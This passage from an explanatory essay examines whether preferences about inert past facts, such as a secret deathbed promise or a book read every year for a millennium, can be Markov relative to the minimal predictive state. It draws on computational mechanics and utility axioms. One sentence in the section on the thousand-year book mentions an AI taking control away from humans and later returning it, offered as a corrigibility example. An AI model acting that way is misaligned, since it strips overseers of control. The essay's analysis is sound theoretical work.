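# Preferences about past events that make no difference to future observations

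## Predictive states, Markov preferences and a secret promise

As an agent acts and observes the results, its record of the past grows. Control engineers, economists and computer scientists usually replace this record with a *state*, a summary of the past that is good enough for the purpose at hand. When the purpose is prediction, there is a smallest such summary. It contains everything the past reveals about future observations and nothing more, so two pasts have the same summary whenever they support the same forecasts.

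People care about some of what that summary leaves out. A man may want to have kept a promise that nobody else knew about. A woman may still mind that her friends once ridiculed someone who never found out, even when the ridicule no longer affects anything observable. A preference is *Markov*, after the mathematician Andrei Markov, if it depends on the past only through the current state. A concern for facts that the state omits therefore seems unable to be Markov. Whether that is right, and how much it would matter, depends on a few definitions that are easy to confuse.

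### The promise

The example used throughout comes from J. J. C. Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), where he already called it "a much discussed sort of case". Two friends are on a desert island, and one is dying. The other controls the dying man's fortune and promises to give it to a jockey club. After his friend dies, the survivor gets home and decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows of the promise, and if anyone asks, he will have to say that the dying man wanted the hospital to have it. Smart later retold the story in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, with a hoard of gold, the South Australian Jockey Club, and a Royal Adelaide Hospital in need of an X-ray machine.

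In the 1956 version, the promise could still affect what people experience later in two ways. The survivor is habitually truthful, so he will feel a strain each time someone asks him what his friend wanted, and somebody might one day find a note washed ashore in a bottle. If we rule out both, the promise can affect later events only through what the survivor chooses to do about it. How to describe what he wants, when he wants to keep a promise of this kind, is a separate question from the moral one of what he ought to do, and answering it requires some technical concepts.

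### Histories and what they predict

A *history* is the sequence of actions taken and observations received up to now. Two histories are *predictively equivalent* if they give the same probabilities to all future observations, whatever actions follow. Churilov (2026), in *Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics*, writes this out as follows. Take any finite string of future actions, **a**, and any string of observations that could accompany it, **o**. Histories h and h′ are equivalent when

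P(**o** | h, do(**a**)) = P(**o** | h′, do(**a**))

for every such pair of strings. The "do" means that the actions enter the calculation as settled from outside, and do not themselves count as evidence. This matters for promises. Anyone who knows the survivor to be a man of his word could use the promise to predict where the money will go, and from there predict everything that follows from its going there. Once the action is fixed by hypothesis, that route from promise to prediction is closed. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, condition on future inputs for a similar reason: without doing so, one could not say which pasts are equivalent until one knew what process was supplying the inputs.

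The *minimal predictive state* is the class of all histories predictively equivalent to the actual one. Researchers in several fields have arrived at this object and given it different names. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, define it for processes that an observer only watches, and call the classes causal states. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the idea to processes with inputs, and keep what they call the field's fundamental assumption, that "only prediction matters". Researchers on predictive state representations use *tests*, which are strings of actions and observations, like histories. According to *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021), histories refer to the past and tests to hypothetical futures. Barnett and Crutchfield assume a process that has been running forever under unchanging laws. A story with a first day fits better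 with the version in Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), *AI in a vat*, where histories begin at time 0.

Churilov proves three things about these classes. The class is enough to predict from, which is immediate from the definition. It can also be updated without going back to the record. Add the same action and the same observation to two equivalent histories: the probability of anything later is now a ratio of two probabilities, and both of these were already equal for the two histories, so the longer histories are equivalent as well. Finally, the class is minimal. Any other summary that gets every prediction right must at least determine the class, because a summary that lumped together two histories with different futures would be wrong about one of them. (The minimal state is also unique up to relabelling, which one of the answers below relies on heavily.)

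An example from Barnett and Crutchfield shows how much a predictive state can leave out. Their Even Process produces strings of 0s and 1s in which the 1s always come in blocks of even length. After an even number of 1s, the next symbol is a fair coin toss, and after an odd number it has to be another 1. An observer only needs to know whether the current run of 1s is odd or even to predict the process as well as possible, so there are two predictive states. Knowing the length of the previous run or the number of runs so far wouldn't improve the prediction.

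An *inert fact* is a fact about the past that makes no difference to the probabilities of future observations once the minimal predictive state is given. Strictly, this covers everything in the history, since Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the past adds nothing to the forecast once the causal state is known. Even the parity of the current run is trivially inert, because the state already contains it. The inert facts worth arguing about are those on which two histories in the same class can differ, such as whether the last completed run had two 1s or four.

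*The Elusive Present* (Ara, James and Crutchfield, 2015) measures something closely related, the "ephemeral" part of an observation, which is information that exists in the present moment and leaves no trace on the future. This quantity also excludes anything that could have been predicted from the past. Inertness has no such condition, so a promise that everyone on the island expected can be as inert as a surprising one.

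Whether a fact is inert is a separate question from whether the agent knows it. A *recorded fact* is one that can be read off the agent's own history. A *latent fact* is a fact about the world that the agent's history does not settle. The survivor heard himself make the promise, so the promise is recorded. Whether his friend silently released him from it just before dying is latent. The existence of a note in a bottle somewhere at sea is also latent, but it is not inert, because the note may turn up. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives a more ordinary example, in which Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to a malaria charity to save someone in Africa and may never see the result. The result is latent for her, although other people could check it. The same essay contrasts this with caring about a being whose existence or condition changes nothing that anyone could observe,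 even by experiment.

### Markov processes and Markov preferences

A process is Markov when, once its present state is known, the rest of its past doesn't help predict its future. Whether a process is Markov therefore depends on what counts as its present state. In the Even Process, the latest symbol is not enough, and neither are the latest ten, because a run of ten 1s could be the end of a longer run of odd or even length. If the state is instead the parity of the current run of 1s, the process is Markov.

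Some state with this property always exists. Rosas and colleagues show that the entire history has it, provided that future actions do not influence earlier outcomes, and they compare this state to Borges's character Funes, who could forget nothing. A state also doesn't have to be good for prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that any function of histories sorts them into "effective states", and they look for the simplest of the sortings that predict best. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) instead defines "telic" states as classes of experience distributions that are equivalent with respect to an agent's goal.

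A *continuation* is what happens from now on, or a lottery over what may happen. A *conditional preference* is an agent's ranking of continuations after a given history. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, derives it from a ranking of whole life paths, each made up of a history and a continuation plan. After history h, the agent weakly prefers plan f to plan g exactly when it weakly prefers the path (h, f) to the path (h, g).

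The larger ranking contains comparisons that the conditional one lacks. For instance, it can rank a plan that follows a traumatic history below the same plan following an elating one. A conditional preference holds the past fixed and compares only futures. The survivor may strongly wish he had never made the promise, but we can't infer anything from that wish alone about where he would rather send the money now.

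A *memoryless*, or Markov, preference ranks continuations the same way after any two histories that end in the same state. Whether a preference is Markov therefore depends on the choice of state, as it does for a process. Planning models often use a narrower concept, a *Markov reward*, which is a number that depends only on the current state or the latest transition.

A Markov process can have a non-Markovian reward. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, give an example with two states, which can be thought of as a switch being off or on. When the switch is off, the agent has two actions, which turn it on with probability 0.1 and 0.5 respectively. When it is on, the agent can leave it on or turn it off, with certainty. The switch's next position depends only on its current position and the agent's action, but the agent receives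 a reward only the first time the switch is on. Someone who sees the switch come on can work out the odds of everything it will do next, but can't tell whether a reward is due without knowing whether the switch has been on before.

The remedy is to add one bit to the state, recording whether the switch has been on before. The two states become four, exactly one of which carries the reward, and the probabilities of the switch's behaviour stay the same. This is *state augmentation*, a routine technique that adds remembered facts to the state so that a history-dependent preference becomes a function of the enlarged state. One use Thiébaux and colleagues have in mind is a care robot that should earn a reward for making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

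Haskell makes the corresponding point that, for preferences, the relevant state may be the entire history even when the physical state is Markov. A process is Markov if the state suffices for forecasting, and a preference is Markov if the state suffices for ranking what might come next, but neither property implies the other.

### The promise in two days

The desert island case reduces to a model small enough to check by hand. On day 1 the agent observes either "promise" or "no promise", each with probability 1/2. On day 2 it gives the money to the club or to the hospital. If it gives to the club, a thank-you letter always follows, and if it gives to the hospital, a new ward always opens. The model then ends.

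| History after day 1 | Action on day 2 | Probability of letter | Probability of new ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| promise | club | 1 | 0 |
| no promise | club | 1 | 0 |
| promise | hospital | 0 | 1 |
| no promise | hospital | 0 | 1 |

The two histories give identical predictions for each action, and only one action remains, so these predictions cover every possible test. The histories are therefore predictively equivalent and share a single minimal predictive state. The promise is a recorded fact because the agent observed it, and it is inert because the state is compatible with either history. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure the memory in a set of states by its entropy, the average uncertainty in bits about which state the process is in. By that measure, the full history on the morning of day 2 holds one bit and the minimal predictive state holds none.

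A slight change to the example reverses this result. Suppose that every promise comes with a note in a bottle, that the bottle reaches shore with probability 1/10, and that a newspaper then exposes a survivor who gave the money to the hospital. A gift to the hospital now leads to exposure with probability 1/10 if the survivor made the promise and 0 if not. A gift to the club still leads to the same predictions either way, but two histories are equivalent only if their predictions agree under every action. The difference in the hospital case therefore puts the histories in separate states, even if the survivor would never give to the hospital. Since the state now has to contain the promise, the promise is no longer inert in the relevant sense.

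In the model, the agent's memory of the promise is part of its history, but later twinges of guilt don't count as observations. If they did, and they came more often after a broken promise than after an ordinary gift to the hospital, the promise would help to predict them and would again be part of the predictive state. The model therefore describes someone who wants to keep the promise for its own sake, rather than to avoid feeling bad.

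### Two questions and three answers

An agent might rank the club above the hospital after "promise", and the hospital above the club after "no promise". Both histories end in the same minimal predictive state, but the rankings differ, so this preference is not memoryless relative to that state. This follows from the definitions and the table.

It leaves two questions open. The first is whether concern for the promise *must* be non-Markov. The agent just described cares in a way that changes what it would rather do next, but there may be ways of caring that do not. The second is whether that agent's preference, which is certainly non-Markov relative to the minimal predictive state, is non-Markov as an objective fact or only because of what one has decided to call the state. Adding one remembered bit to the state was enough to make the reward for the switch Markov, and adding one would do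 the same for the promise.

According to the first answer, the process itself determines the minimal predictive state, so concern for a fact that this state does not determine is non-Markov, whatever it is called. According to the second, concern for the past is non-Markov only if it changes how the agent ranks continuations, and an agent can value having kept its promises without any change in that ranking. According to the third, the result only relabels an existing distinction between what helps to predict and what an agent cares about, and the same preference becomes Markov once the state includes the promise.

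## The case that the minimal predictive state settles the matter

Much of the appeal of this view comes from a dispute about rational behaviour. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, that person acts as though maximising the expected value of some utility function. (One of the axioms, transitivity, forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.) The theorem applies to lotteries over any kind of outcome, including states of the world at a single moment and *trajectories*, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end. The choice between these two determines whether the theorem rules out any behaviour.

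*Consequentialism & corrigibility* explains the difference with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and keeps going. If the customer cares about which pizza they end up with, they are wasting their money. But they may instead just enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen and back, in which case they are buying cheap entertainment and their behavior isn't self-defeating.

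Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, generalised the point in 2018. For any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions given the history so far, one can define a utility function that gives a trajectory the value 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, which is the maximum. So if utility may depend on whole trajectories, any behaviour maximises some utility function, and no observer could prove from an agent's conduct that it is acting against its own preferences.

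If utility may depend only on states, some behaviour is ruled out. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, imagines an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. It is back where it started with $150 less. If it cares only about where it is and how much money it has, and would rather have more money than less, no utility function over states makes the round trip worthwhile. (An agent that is indifferent between all states can still do as it likes, so the restriction only has force together with some assumption about what the agent wants.)

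Ngo questions whether the traveller is really back in the same state, since it is slightly older, may have tanned, and remembers the journey. If the state includes all of this, no state ever recurs, and every pattern of choices becomes permissible again. We usually ignore such details, as we ignore the exact pattern of static on a television, but the axioms don't require us to. Someone has to define a state, and Ngo doubts that anyone can do so without appealing to what humans happen to find important.

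Predictive equivalence looks like a way to do that. Its definition uses actions, observations and probabilities, but not anyone's preferences. The traveller's sunburn belongs to the state because it changes the odds of peeling skin next week. The route belongs to the state only if it changes the odds of what the traveller would observe under some course of action still open to them.

Shalizi and Crutchfield describe their aim as letting a process describe itself "on its own terms". To warn against the alternative, they quote the Chinese encyclopedia invented by Borges, which sorts animals into categories that include those belonging to the Emperor, stray dogs, and "those that have just broken a flower vase". They object that we learn nothing about animals from this classification. A defender of the view can object in the same way to sorting castaways by whether they made a secret promise,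 because the distinction may be real but does not help us predict what will happen.

### A coin and a golden mean

Any special authority the predictive state has must come from more than leaving preferences out of its definition. Sorting histories by their length or by their first observation also leaves preferences out, and nobody would think those sortings had any special authority. A set of theorems distinguishes the predictive state, and two examples from Barnett and Crutchfield make these theorems easier to follow.

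The simplest example is a coin of known bias. Whether the coin is fair or heavily biased, past tosses don't change the probability of any future sequence, so all histories belong to one class. There is therefore only one predictive state, and it holds zero bits of memory. A person who wants the next toss to match the first has a preference that this state can't express, because the state is the same whether the first toss came up heads or tails.

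The *golden mean process* produces sequences of 0s and 1s in which two 0s never occur in a row. After a 0, the next symbol is always a 1. After a 1, it is a fair coin toss. An observer who knows the last symbol therefore knows everything relevant, and there are two predictive states, one for each possible last symbol. Since half of all 1s precede a 0, and every 0 follows a 1, there are half as many 0s as 1s. The process is in the first state two thirds of the time and in the second one third of the time, which gives an entropy of

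−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The observer could also keep less of the past than the last symbol, or more.

| What the observer keeps | Memory, in bits | Uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.918 |
| the last symbol | 0.918 | 0.667 |
| the last two symbols | 1.585 | 0.667 |
| the whole past | no limit | 0.667 |

An observer who remembers nothing can only say that a 1 has probability 2/3. An observer who remembers the last symbol faces one bit of uncertainty two thirds of the time and none otherwise, an average of 0.667 bits. (Barnett and Crutchfield print 0.918 for this average as well, apparently by mistake.) Remembering two symbols means distinguishing three equally common pairs, 01, 10 and 11, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of memory and doesn't improve the forecast.

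### Sufficient, minimal and unique

Shalizi and Crutchfield prove in general what the table shows for one process. Churilov's versions of sufficiency and minimality, given in the previous section, compare probabilities directly. Shalizi and Crutchfield use entropy instead, which lets them measure how much worse one choice of state is than another.

A summary of the past can't leave less uncertainty about the future than the whole past does, because it is computed from the past and can't add information. The predictive states are sufficient because they match this limit for futures of every length. Each state gives the future the same conditional probabilities as the histories in it.

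*Minimality.* Suppose a rival summary predicts just as well. It can't put two histories with different futures into the same cell, because its forecast for that cell would then be a mixture of two different probability distributions, and the entropy of such a mixture is always greater than the average entropy of its parts. In the first row of the table, for example, lumping the two states together raises the uncertainty from 0.667 to 0.918. Each of the rival's cells must therefore lie inside a single predictive state, so the cell determines the predictive state. Since a variable has at least as much entropy as anything it determines, the rival needs at least as much memory.

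*Uniqueness.* Suppose now that the rival R predicts as well as the predictive state S and also uses exactly the same finite amount of memory. The information that two variables share is the same from either side:

H(S) − H(S | R) = H(R) − H(R | S).

Here H(S | R) is the uncertainty about S that remains once R is known. It is zero because R determines S. The first terms on each side are equal by assumption, so H(R | S) must also be zero, which means S determines R. R and S are therefore the same state under different labels, except possibly on a set of histories with total probability zero.

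These results give the view its claim to objectivity. Shalizi and Crutchfield remark that, without the minimality theorem, one could keep elaborating a model's internal states without changing the observations it generates. The model's memory would then grow without bound, and its size would reflect the modeller's taste rather than the process. On this view, adding a bit to the state to record the secret promise is such an elaboration. It makes the preference Markov, but only by adding an arbitrary distinction to the state.

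To prove these theorems, Shalizi and Crutchfield assume that observations are discrete, the laws of the process don't change over time, the exact probabilities are known, and nobody has outside information to predict with. They also point out that predictive states are optimal for "the hardest job", forecasting futures of all lengths. A smaller set of states may do equally well for someone who only needs to look ten steps ahead.

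### Adding actions

A castaway with money to give away can act as well as observe, so the theorems have to cover processes that respond to an agent's actions. Barnett and Crutchfield prove counterparts of all three theorems for what they call the *ε-transducer*. It consists of the predictive states and a table that gives, for each state and action, the probability of every pair of next observation and next state.

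The table doesn't depend on the agent's habits, although the amount of memory in use does. One of their examples is a device that outputs 1 when its current and previous inputs are both 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. It has two predictive states, one for each value of the previous input. It uses no memory if its inputs are all 1s, because it stays in one state, and it uses one bit if they are fair coin tosses. Histories divide into the same two classes in both cases. An agent's preferences could affect what it does, and therefore how often it visits a state, but not which histories the state contains.

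Rosas and colleagues reach the same object by merging states. They start with any model of the world, with any number of internal states, and allow two states to be merged if, for every action, both give the same probabilities for the next observation and for moving into each group of merged states. They call a model *predictive* if its state contains no information about future observations beyond what the history already provides. Their Theorem 3 is that merging as many states as possible in a predictive model always produces the ε-transducer, up to relabelling. A corollary is that the ε-transducer is the smallest predictive model.

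The two-day promise illustrates this. Suppose a model's state on day 2 includes a bit recording whether there was a promise. Both values of the bit give the same predictions for each gift, and the model then ends, so the two states merge and the bit is removed. Someone who started with a far more elaborate model, which also tracked the weather on the island and the exact wording of the promise, would reach the same minimal state if none of this affected what happens after the gift.

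The word "predictive" matters here, because Rosas and colleagues show that a model can sometimes use fewer states if it allows negative "probabilities", although nobody can then simulate its states. The result also depends on the agent's *interface*, the set of actions and observations open to it. In one of their examples, a robot can shuffle a deck of cards or move the top card to the bottom, and it sees only whether the top card is red or black. What it saw before the last shuffle no longer helps it predict anything. A robot that could read the numbers on the cards would have different predictive states. A defender of the view can accept this, because what an agent can see and do is a fact about its situation, not its wishes. Still, the minimal predictive state is objective only as a fact about a process seen through a particular interface.

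### What a function of the state cannot register

The next step is a short proof. Write ε(h) for the minimal predictive state after history h. Let F be any quantity that depends on the history only through that state, so that F(h) = f(ε(h)) for some function f. Now take two histories, h and h′, that belong to the same class but differ on some inert fact, such as whether there was a promise. Because they belong to the same class, ε(h) = ε(h′), and so

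F(h) = f(ε(h)) = f(ε(h′)) = F(h′).

Nothing in the argument depends on what f is, so making it more complicated doesn't help.

The same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose an agent values a continuation c after history h at V(h, c) = f(ε(h), c). If ε(h) = ε(h′), then V(h, c) = V(h′, c) for every c, so the agent ranks all continuations the same way after both histories. An agent that strictly prefers the club after "promise" and the hospital after "no promise" therefore has no value function of this form. A Markov reward that depends on the latest transition cannot represent this preference on day 2 either, because giving to the club and receiving a thank-you letter is the same transition from the single state whether or not the gift fulfils a promise.

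A state can still carry some information about an inert fact. In the golden mean process, if the last symbol is 0, the one before it was certainly 1, but if the last symbol is 1, the one before it was equally likely to have been 0 or 1. Someone who cares about the symbol before last can therefore determine it from the state only in the first case. The proof applies only where histories in the same class differ on the fact, which is where the arguments about promises arise.

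### From predicting to comparing

So a castaway who ranks his options by the promise has a preference that is non-Markov *relative to the minimal predictive state*, which is unique. To call the preference non-Markov without qualification, we need the further premise that whatever suffices to predict the future should also suffice to compare possible futures.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) explicitly states a premise of this kind. In its example, an agent reaches a junction by one of two routes and must then choose between two destinations. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms allow the agent to prefer one destination if it came by the first route and the other if it came by the second. An agent with these preferences would have to consult its past at the junction. The paper says that in a world where the present state has all the information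 needed for prediction, it "seems reasonable" that the state should also have all the information needed to compare future events. It adds this as an axiom, called memorylessness.

They offer no further argument for the axiom, and their need to add it shows that the usual requirements of rationality don't imply it. They also assume it for a world whose states are already specified, and those states must be sufficient for prediction but need not be minimal. If the states included a promise bit, an agent could keep its promises and still satisfy the axiom. The axiom rules out concern for inert facts only if it applies to every state that suffices for prediction, including the smallest one.

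There is one class of preferences for which the premise is provably true. Suppose that utility is a function u of future observations alone. The expected utility of a course of action **a** after history h is then

Σ P(**o** | h, do(**a**)) u(**o**),

where the sum runs over possible strings of future observations **o**. The predictive state fixes every probability in this sum, so it fixes the ranking of all courses of action. The premise is therefore correct for anyone who cares only about what is still to be observed. But the man who wants to keep his promise isn't such a person, and to assume that he ought to be is to assume the conclusion.

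Rosas and colleagues come close to the premise when they discuss the robot with the cards. They write that its predictive state reflects all the information that such an agent "could ever want to take into account" to act in an informed way. They also allow an agent's observations to include a reward signal, and the remark is right if everything the agent wants reaches it through such a signal. It would also be right for the promise if the castaway received a signal on day 2 whenever he gave to the club after a promise. The two histories would then lead to different predictions, and the promise would enter the predictive state. But the definition of that state was supposed to be independent of preferences, and adding this signal puts a preference among the observations.

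A more principled defence would appeal to evidence. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* concerns agents that don't perceive their reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by some experiment. Two histories in the same class give the same odds for the results of every experiment the agent could still carry out. If the correct reward were 1 after one history and 0 after the other, no later experiment could show which was correct. So a reward that future experiments can always reveal has to be a function of the predictive state. This is a reason to accept the premise for some purposes, such as when an outside auditor must check the reward later and can't rely on the agent's memory. It is less clear why the castaway should accept it, since he heard himself make the promise and doesn't need an experiment to find out whether he made it.

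Simplicity is a reason to prefer the minimal predictive state only for tasks that this state can do. Shalizi and Crutchfield, who invoke Occam's razor for their theorems, say that one must first fix what is to be "done", and they fix it as accurate prediction. If the task is instead to rank options for someone who cares about promises, the minimal predictive state fails, and being smaller than a state that succeeds is no advantage. Prediction is also not enough for a task that Rosas and colleagues themselves study, working backwards from an undesirable outcome to find out how it came about.

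In practice, people probably accept the premise more because it is useful than because of any of these arguments. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup observe that the whole foundation of reinforcement learning, the field that trains agents by reward, relies on the Markov assumption, which lets researchers treat the field purely as a matter of maximising reward. They argue that once the agent has to construct a state itself, a further principle that isn't about reward is necessary. Prediction could supply that principle, but so could other things.

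### The thousand-year book

The premise also prevents the problem that began the dispute, which is that any behaviour is rational if preferences may depend on whole trajectories. Whether that is a good enough reason to adopt the premise depends on what else it excludes.

Ngo imagines an author who wants a book to have at least one reader every year for the next thousand years. There may be no single moment when the state of the world shows whether the author has succeeded. For example, 600 years in, the records of whether anyone read the book in the 400th year may be missing or forged.

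To compare this with the promise, suppose a very long-lived trustee has watched over the book from the start and remembers its history, although every other trace has disappeared. Each year the trustee can pay for a public reading or save the money. If the book has had a reader in every year so far, and would otherwise have none this year, the reading is worth paying for. If there was a gap in the year 400, the goal has already failed, and the trustee might as well save the money. The two histories give the same predictions for either choice, so they share a predictive state, but the trustee's preferences after them differ. By the premise, the trustee is wrong to let what happened in the year 400 affect the choice.

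That is hard to believe. The wish is unusual but intelligible, and someone who pursued it would not be like the restaurant customer who pays to end up back where they started. The verdict also depends on facts that seem irrelevant to the wish. Suppose anyone can still consult a library's register of every reading. Its contents depend on what happened in the year 400, so the gap is now part of the predictive state, and the trustee's preference is Markov. If the library burns down with the register in it, the same preference becomes non-Markov, although what the trustee wants has not changed.

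Ngo thinks that such preferences are common. Shah suggested to him the case of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through, and who wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. People who follow moral rules or try to act virtuously, as almost everyone does to some extent, also seem to care about what they do along the way. *Consequentialism & corrigibility* gives an example from AI design. A ranking of states long after a plan is over can't distinguish a plan that keeps humans in control throughout from one in which an AI takes control away from them and much later gives it back.

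The laws of quantum mechanics are reversible, so in principle the exact state of the universe in the year 600 contains enough information to work out who read what in the year 400. Ngo considers the objection that the past is therefore never lost, and rejects it, partly because predictions about an agent's behaviour shouldn't depend on such fine details of physics. He adds that if the objection succeeded, it would remove the reason for using states, because a state that encoded the whole past would let utility depend on the whole past, and Shah's construction would work again. The objection doesn't apply to predictive states anyway, since they include only those traces of the past that some action could bring to the agent's attention.

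A defender could instead give up the premise and keep the theorems. "Non-Markov" would then be a description, not a criticism, and the trustee and the castaway would be people whose preferences require more memory than their predictions do. This position is consistent, and nothing about the book counts against it. But it no longer determines which preferences a rational agent may have, so it can't settle the dispute between Shah and Yudkowsky.

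Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written on decision theory, proposed a different way to settle the matter in reply to Ngo. Yudkowsky had argued that highly optimised agents will appear coherent. Wei Dai took the reason to be that the process that shaped such an agent will tend to detect and correct behaviour that is a clear loss by the standards of that process. If so, the relevant outcomes are groups of trajectories, rather than states or complete trajectories. Two trajectories belong to the same group if no optimisation process within our reach is likely to distinguish between them.

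This deals with Shah's construction. Nobody is likely to care whether an agent twitches according to one random sequence or another, so trajectories with either sequence belong to the same group, and no utility function over groups can make one sequence uniquely best. Such a function can still express a preference about the thousand-year book, because people might well care whether it had a reader every year, and the same goes for the secret promise. Ngo replied by quoting and endorsing Shah's earlier remark that an argument of this kind rests on particular empirical facts about humans, or about whatever else builds agents. Ngo added that, in that case, arguing from coherence doesn't help very much.

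The minimal predictive state has to include the rustling of leaves if it slightly improves a forecast of the next rustle, however little anyone cares about it, and it leaves out the gap in the year 400 however much the trustee cares. Wei Dai's grouping leaves out the rustling and includes the gap, but only because it depends on what agents might want, which predictive equivalence was meant to avoid.

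## The case that only some concern for the past is non-Markov

The proof in the previous section applies to anything an agent computes from its current state. On the morning of day 2, no such computation can reveal whether there was a promise. But someone who hates making promises can count the penalty when he makes one. Where he sends the money the next morning doesn't change that penalty, so he can decide without remembering the promise.

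This man cares about an inert fact, yet his preference is memoryless relative to the minimal predictive state. So on the second view, whether concern for the past is non-Markov depends on how the past fact enters the agent's preferences and on which of several requirements one means by "Markov".

### Three survivors

If no promise was made, a gift to the hospital is worth 3 to each of three survivors in the two-day model, and a gift to the club is worth 0. The survivors differ about what a promise changes.

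The *regretful* survivor loses 2 if he made the promise, whether or not he keeps it. The *faithful* survivor loses 5 if he made the promise and then gives to the hospital. The *defiant* survivor resents promises extracted at deathbeds, so giving to the hospital is worth 6 to him if he promised the money to a jockey club.

| | Promise, club | Promise, hospital | No promise, club | No promise, hospital |
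|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regretful | −2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Faithful | 0 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Defiant | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The regretful survivor does better by 3 if he gives to the hospital, whether or not there was a promise. The defiant survivor does better by 6 or by 3. Neither has a reason to consult the past on day 2.

The faithful survivor does better if he remembers whether he made a promise. If he gives to the club after a promise and to the hospital otherwise, he earns 0 half the time and 3 half the time, an average of 1.5. If he has to choose without knowing which history he is in, he averages 0.5 by giving to the hospital, 0 by giving to the club, and something in between by tossing a coin. Memory therefore raises the best average he can get by 1.

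### From end states to transitions

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start with agents who satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and see what happens to the utility function as they add a further axiom. The most restrictive one they consider is *path-obliviousness*. Take two lotteries over trajectories, L and M, that begin in the same state. Replace them with L̃ and M̃, which begin together in some other state but lead to the same final states with the same probabilities. The axiom requires that, for any probability p and any lotteries N and K,

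pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)K ⇔ pL̃ + (1 − p)N ≽ pM̃ + (1 − p)K,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". If every state is reachable from some starting state, an agent satisfies this axiom exactly when there is a function φ of states such that a trajectory τ from s to s′ has the utility

u(τ) = φ(s′) − φ(s).

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think it is reasonable to count only the endpoints in chess or freestyle swimming, but not in gymnastics or figure skating, where it matters how one performs.

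One can relax this by giving every state along the way a reward and adding the rewards up. (When a process ends in a recognisable final state, end-state utility is the special case in which only final states carry a reward.)

Applied to minimal predictive states, both requirements exclude far more than concern for promises. The two-day model ends once the letter arrives or the ward opens. No future observations remain, so all completed histories are predictively equivalent, and every life passes through the same three states: the start, the morning of day 2, and the end. Any utility of the end state, and any sum of rewards on states, therefore gives all these lives the same value. Even someone who prefers hospitals to jockey clubs and has no opinion about promises would fail both requirements. If the model continued and the ward kept treating patients, the end states would differ and this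 person would pass. The regretful survivor would still fail, because no state would record the promise. On these two readings of "Markov", all concern for inert facts is non-Markov, but so is a figure skating judge's concern for the jump before last.

Most planning models put rewards on transitions instead. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) allows such a reward to depend on a state, an action and the next state. Even that isn't enough for the regretful survivor, since day 1 leads from the same starting state to the same next state whether or not he makes the promise.

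The two cases differ in the observation, and there are good precedents for including it in the transition. Each entry in the table of Barnett and Crutchfield's ε-transducer pairs the next state with an observation. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) does without states and defines a transition as an observation together with an action. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives the agent a stream of "events", whose probabilities may depend in any way on the state, the action and the next state.

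Once transitions include their observations, the regretful survivor's preference is easy to express. He receives −2 when he observes "promise", +3 when the new ward opens, and 0 otherwise, which gives the totals in his row of the table. This is an ordinary Markov reward that accounts for the promise even though the state omits it.

Whether the faithful survivor counts as Markov depends on how one divides a life into transitions. Bowling and colleagues pair each observation with the action that follows it. If the survivor could give the money away the moment he made the promise, "promise, then hospital" would be a single transition, and a Markov reward could penalise it, so he would count as Markov too. In Smart's story he has to get home first, so the promise and the gift fall into different transitions.

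The axiom behind sums of this kind is *additivity*. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two pasts that end in the same state, and let L and M be lotteries that begin there. Then for any p, N and K,

p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K ⇔ p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K,

where τ₁·L means τ₁ followed by L. In other words, swapping one past for the other never changes which lottery the agent prefers, even if the lotteries also differ in what happens with the remaining probability. Because N and K can differ, the agent has to weigh the gap between L and M against the gap between N and K. Additivity therefore fixes the size of the gap as well as its direction. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, given the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, it holds exactly when

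u(t·τ) = r(t) + u(τ)

for every transition t and everything τ that follows it.

### Memoryless preferences

The loosest of the four requirements is *memorylessness*. In Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's version, for every trajectory τ that ends in the state where L and M begin,

τ·L ≽ τ·M ⇔ L ≽ M.

The previous section discussed why one might accept this axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also prove that an agent satisfies it, together with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, exactly when

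u(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)u(τ), with m(t) > 0.

The reward r(t) is the value of the transition itself. The multiplier m(t) scales the value of everything after it. Additivity requires every multiplier to be 1. The defiant survivor's preference requires a multiplier of 2 for "promise" and 1 for "no promise", so it is memoryless but not additive.

Their axiom compares L and M as lives with no past at all. For minimal predictive states it is more natural to compare two pasts that could really have happened. The following is an adaptation of their axiom, which they don't state themselves. For any histories h and h′ with ε(h) = ε(h′), and any lotteries L and M over continuations,

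h·L ≽ h·M ⇔ h′·L ≽ h′·M.

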